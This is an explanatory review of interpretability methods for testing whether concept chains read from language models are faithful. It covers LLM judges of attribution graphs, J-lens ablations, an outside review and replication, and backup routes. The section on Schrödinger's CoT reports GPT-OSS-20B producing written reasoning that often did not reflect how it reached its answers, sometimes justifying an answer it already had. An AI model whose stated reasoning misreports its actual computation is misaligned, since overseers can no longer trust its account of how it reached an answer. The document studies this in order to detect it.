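Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to grade whole graphs. GPT-5 mini first described the features in graphs from Gemma 2 2B and sorted them into groups. GPT-5.4 then scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept or a genuine chain of reasoning. A score of 1 or 2 meant no evidence, and a score of 9 or 10 meant a textbook example.

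Patel and colleagues do not report how often the judge's scores agreed with people's. They used the scores to narrow 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia sentences to ten, reviewed those, and found two interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the graph contained groups related to rivers. The model's continuation named a fork of the Flathead River, so the model may have been planning ahead. We cannot tell from this how many of the 990 graphs the judge filtered out were interesting.

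They tested the grouping step more thoroughly. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing these groups generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. The researchers also compared the groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs by asking a language model which of ten features belonged to a group. The model was right 67% of the time for human-made groups and 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size.

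A group can score well on such a test without revealing a step in the computation, because the test measures whether the group's features belong together. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names just referred to digits or other symbols in the prompt. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the score for picking the right feature was 87%, where guessing would give 10%.

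Arora and colleagues tested their automatic descriptions more strictly, by requiring each description to predict the group's measured contributions. But in their comparison with a human expert, they used the best of 20 automatic descriptions for each group, which gave the language model an advantage.

The judge is told to assess whether the model actually uses a hidden concept to reach its answer, but it receives only the prompt, the answer, the model's confidence, and descriptions of the groups and features, without the results of any intervention. Its score therefore mainly measures how plausible the chain looks. The judge would probably reject a chain from Dallas to Houston to Austin because the step through Houston makes little sense. It might accept France as a step from the Eiffel Tower to Paris because that step is plausible, even if the model had memorised the answer.

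Researchers could measure this weakness by testing judges on models whose mechanisms are known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* provides 84 circuits with 163 labelled components for testing explanations written by language models. A similar set for judges would need to include plausible chains that the models do not use.

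## Whether a high-scoring path is faithful to the computation

A chain is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. A plausible, high-scoring chain can still be unfaithful, so researchers need tests that unfaithful chains are likely to fail.

### Four tests

Suppose "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 4 on the Dallas prompt and trails it by 4 when "Oakland" replaces "Dallas". These invented leads are 8 points apart. We can use them to test the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin:

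- Necessity: removing the chain changes the answer. We run the Dallas prompt but replace the activations for Texas with those for California from the Oakland run. If the lead of "Austin" falls from 4 to 1, the model was using the chain.
- Sufficiency: the chain alone restores the answer. We run the Oakland prompt and insert only the Texas activations from the Dallas run. If the lead rises from −4 to 2, the chain has restored 6 of the 8 points.
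- Completeness: little of the effect lies outside the chain. In the necessity run, "Austin" still led by 1 when it should have trailed by 4, so 5 of the 8 points survived without Texas. This chain is necessary but far from complete.
- Prediction: the chain foretells the result of a new intervention. If it is right, replacing Texas with Ohio should give "Columbus", and changing "Dallas" to "Houston" in the prompt should leave the answer at "Austin".

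Whether the chain is sufficient depends on the activations outside it. The Oakland prompt still calls for a capital, so only Texas is missing. If we instead replaced all the other activations with averages over unrelated prompts, nothing outside the chain would lead the model to name a capital, and the chain would fail unless it included the "say a capital" branch.

A prediction is most convincing when it specifies a particular wrong answer and researchers write it down before the experiment. In the Gemma study by Zahedi and colleagues, if a chain with Texas at the word "is" had been right, swapping Texas for California there should have made the model answer "Sacramento". The model answered "California", so that chain failed the test.

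Of the four scores, only order and causal links bear directly on these tests:

| Score | Bearing on the tests |
|---|---|
| Order | Gives a prediction: changing Texas should take effect at lower layers than changing Austin |
| Strength | None directly, but it helps researchers choose which concepts to test |
| Causal links | Necessity from removing a concept, sufficiency from inserting it, completeness from what remains, and prediction from new swaps |
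| Final confidence | None directly, but the tests measure changes in it |

### Removing the J-space

Researchers can also test whether a whole class of concepts is necessary at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this for the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the broad ablation mentioned earlier. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position. They spared the directions for likely next tokens so that the model could not fail just because it had lost the word it was about to write. The ablation had light, medium and heavy versions, which differed in the range of layers.

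Removing ten vectors could remove most of what a layer holds in this form. About 25 are typically active at once, but Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that many of these are redundant. They cite later analyses that found only one or two coherent ideas per layer.

The researchers tried the ablation on 14 tasks:

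| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at heavy strength | MMLU multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical |
| Accuracy or quality fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, analogies, trivia questions, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
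| Much larger without written steps than with them | School mathematics problems, tested both ways |

The ablation changed the model's answers to two-hop questions much more than its next-token predictions on ordinary text. When the ablation was strong, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell to near zero. The predictions it disrupted on ordinary text depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

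Most of the tasks the model could still do after the ablation need only a short answer chosen from the prompt or a fixed set, while many of those it failed require it to write freely. The ablation might therefore have damaged writing in general. In a separate experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing more vectors, or removing them from later layers, tended to make responses less coherent. But damage to writing can't explain the whole pattern, because the model failed completely on two-hop questions, which need only a word or so, and still did fairly well on mathematics with written steps, which needs a long response.

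The results support using lens readings in the J-space to build chains when a question requires unwritten steps. They also give a reason to distrust such chains on tasks the model can still do without its most active J-lens directions. For example, if a lens shows "angry" and then "negative" while the model classifies a review, the chain looks sensible, but the model can evidently classify reviews without those directions.

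Even for two-hop questions, the ablation does not show that any particular chain is necessary. It removes Texas along with everything else on the list, including words such as "capital" that the model may need for other reasons. To test the chain, researchers have to remove Texas alone and compare the effect with that of removing an unrelated concept.

The experiments also give reasons to doubt that such a path is complete. In the attribution graph for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the final 7 never appeared as a named node, and most of its contribution came from outside the J-space. Swapping out the J-lens direction for 7 made the expected new answer much more likely, but 49 remained the top prediction. A chain of 21, 42 and 49 may list the intermediate results correctly but omit how the model adds the 7.

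### An outside review and replication

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. Nanda was persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" that stores some intermediate variables during a pass through the layers. Nanda thinks the J-space only approximates this space, because many concepts have no single token and averaging over prompts gives noisy directions.

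Nanda also accepted that the J-lens finds this space better than the logit lens does, though both work. Much of the measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens, since single-token versions of the J-lens were only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. The advantage may also depend on the model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens beat the logit lens in only one of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 medium, and by a single rank. GPT-2 is old and far smaller than the Claude models, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

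Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Errors in a direction matter more when researchers intervene on it than when they only read it, because removing an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept. The J-lens also finds variables but not the algorithm that connects them, so a list containing Texas and Austin does not show how the model got from one to the other.

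With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda repeated many of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts. The review says that the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model reports having thought of | Weak positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
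| Intermediate concepts in prompts in other languages | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Passages that hint at an unnamed idea | Low scores, but relevant words ranked highly |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

Nanda thinks the failures may come from experimental error or from Qwen being a weaker model. The two-hop result matters most for judging chains, because a model could produce it without taking a second hop. On the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might work out in parallel that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, then add the two together. If the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a "capital" direction, swapping France for Italy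 would produce Rome without any lookup of Italy's capital.

If this explanation is right, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, which counts against the explanation. In some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps were about equally effective. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris that are related in this simple way. So the 52% success rate that *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found for two-hop swaps in the same Qwen model is not enough to show that the model takes both hops.

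### Interventions that change the mechanism

All four tests assume that the model keeps working the same way when researchers change something inside it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) challenges this assumption. The study, led from Brown University, tested the written reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, on sums of two three-digit numbers.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed numbers in the model's written reasoning to test whether the model used them. For 111 + 435, the reasoning included "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641. They ran this test on five steps in each of 256 problems. On average, the model gave the answer implied by the change only 39.3% of the time. Even at the fourth step, where it only had to copy the final sum,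 it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original answer.

In the second experiment, the model continued its reasoning freely after the change, and the researchers labelled 60 of these continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the other 23.3%, it reached the right answer by adding an unnecessary step or by ignoring what it had written. These last cases suggest that the model sometimes justified an answer it already had.

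The model may hardly use its written steps, or it may use them in normal runs and stop relying on them when it detects an error. To test the second explanation, Kang and colleagues made the change inside the model, one layer at a time, at the step where it adds the tens. Changes in layers 5–19 usually produced the altered answer, while changes in lower or higher layers usually left the original. They suggest that the lower layers check the text for errors, so a change made above them goes undetected. By the highest layers, the model has already determined its answer.

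They then controlled which positions the model attended to at the same step, by copying attention patterns from 20 other problems:

| Attention pattern | Answer follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs that also had an altered number | 14.7% |
| Copied from normal runs | 73.3% |

The second row controls for the act of copying a pattern, which had no such effect, so the rise to 73.3% comes from using a normal pattern. This is good evidence that the altered number changed where the model drew information from. A researcher who saw only the 21.1% would have greatly underestimated how much the model normally depends on that step. The effect was smaller at most of the other steps, however, and the experiment covers only one simple task.

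The objection also applies to unwritten concepts, though probably less strongly. An altered number in the text passes through every layer, and the correct 511 is still written just before it. A swap from Texas to California in the middle layers leaves fewer layers in which the model can detect a conflict. But "Dallas" is still in the prompt, and later layers can use it to restore Texas. Similarly, the looped model Ouro recomputed the original concept after a swap.

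The best reply is to make smaller edits, use several kinds of intervention and check whether their results agree. Swapping two directions disturbs an activation less than replacing all of it, but even small edits can be disruptive. Changing one digit was enough to redirect GPT-OSS-20B's attention. Using several methods helps because each has a different weakness. Ablation removes information without replacing it, a swap inserts a concept that conflicts with the prompt, and patching brings in other information from the second run.

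In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, the J-lens readings and the patching agreed in this way, giving about the same depths for 21, 42 and 49. Nanda considers this strong support. The patching did not use the J-lens, which rules out many ways the lens result could be spurious. But these interventions all create a conflict with the prompt, so they could all trigger the same change of mechanism.

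We can use a model's own mistakes to test a chain without intervening on the model. If the model wrongly places a town in Oklahoma and the chain is faithful, the model should answer "Oklahoma City" when asked for the capital of the town's state. This evidence is only correlational, but the test can't have altered the mechanism.

Interventions can also make an unused concept look important. Kang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Makelov and others, which found that changing a representation can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal runs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for Texas and −1 for California, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a later layer would make the model answer "Sacramento" if it were negative.

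Now suppose a researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1), which does distinguish the two states. Copying the California value along this direction turns the Texas vector (1, 0) into (0, −1). The second coordinate is now negative, so the model answers "Sacramento", as a chain through Texas would predict. But the model never used either coordinate to carry the state. Copying each coordinate separately doesn't change the answer, because the first has no effect on it and the second is 0 in both runs.

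### Backup routes

Some components act as backups when researchers disable others, which one study called the "hydra effect". Kang and colleagues note that the backups in earlier studies did the same job as the components they replaced. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the replacement route no longer depended on the written step, so the reasoning text no longer described how the model reached its answer.

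A backup route can make a step the model uses look unnecessary. The table shows three invented models in which "Austin" normally leads by 6. One route to the answer goes through Texas, and the other goes directly from Dallas.

| Model | Remove Texas | Remove the direct route | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas unused, direct route supplies all 6 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Texas supplies all 6, direct route supplies 5 if Texas is missing | 5 | 6 | 0 |
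| Each route supplies 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the second model, removing Texas lowers the lead only from 6 to 5. A researcher might therefore conclude that Texas hardly matters, even though it supplied the whole lead in the normal run. Removing the direct route distinguishes the two models, because the lead disappears only in the first.

Researchers can also expose a backup by holding it at its normal value while removing the main route. In the second model, the direct route would stay at 0 and the lead would fall to 0. Copying normal attention patterns into GPT-OSS-20B used the same principle. But researchers have to know where the backup is. Testing every pair among 100 components would take 4,950 experiments, and some backups may involve more than two components.

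In one case from the replication on Qwen, the type of intervention mattered. Nanda's team found that Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" appeared in the J-lens on ambiguous sentences. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally recognised the pun. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens' directions, one response praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Removing the directions or pushing at only one position had little effect. The model may have had the information in several places. A stronger push may also have damaged the model, a possibility the researchers say is hard to rule out.

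A failed necessity test therefore needs a positive control, a case where the same intervention should work and does. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) includes such controls in a study of whether the J-space records which concept fills which role in a sentence. The controls help distinguish a real absence from a weak measurement, a fault of the lens or a peculiarity of one model. For the Dallas prompt, we could ask the model which state Dallas is in. If removing Texas changes that answer but leaves "Austin" unchanged, the intervention works, and the remaining explanations are that the model didn't need Texas or that a backup took over.

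### Models with known mechanisms

The most direct test of a method is to use it on a model whose mechanism researchers already know. Knowing the correct steps of a task is not enough, because the model may not use them. Liang and Pan knew every intermediate value in their arithmetic task, but their small model did not form all of those values on longer problems, so a search for the expected steps would have missed how it worked.

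Goodfire's comparison of circuit tracing with an earlier account of GPT-2 Small comes closer. But the earlier account also came from experiments on the model, so where the two disagree, we can't be sure which is wrong.

Models built to carry out a given program avoid this problem, and the MIB benchmark includes one. The benchmark scores how well a method finds the parts of the network that belong to the mechanism. Finding those parts is different from checking an ordered chain of concepts, because a method could find all the right attention heads and still mislabel what they compute.

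Researchers could test a method for scoring chains on a model built to look up a state and then its capital. They would add a copy of the state that no later layer reads, and a backup route that operates only when the main one fails. A reliable method should accept the main chain, reject the one through the unused copy, and show that the backup is inactive in normal runs. No published study appears to have tested chains of lens readings this way, so nobody knows how often a high-scoring chain is false. In the review, Nanda calls for more data on how often the J-lens gives false positives.
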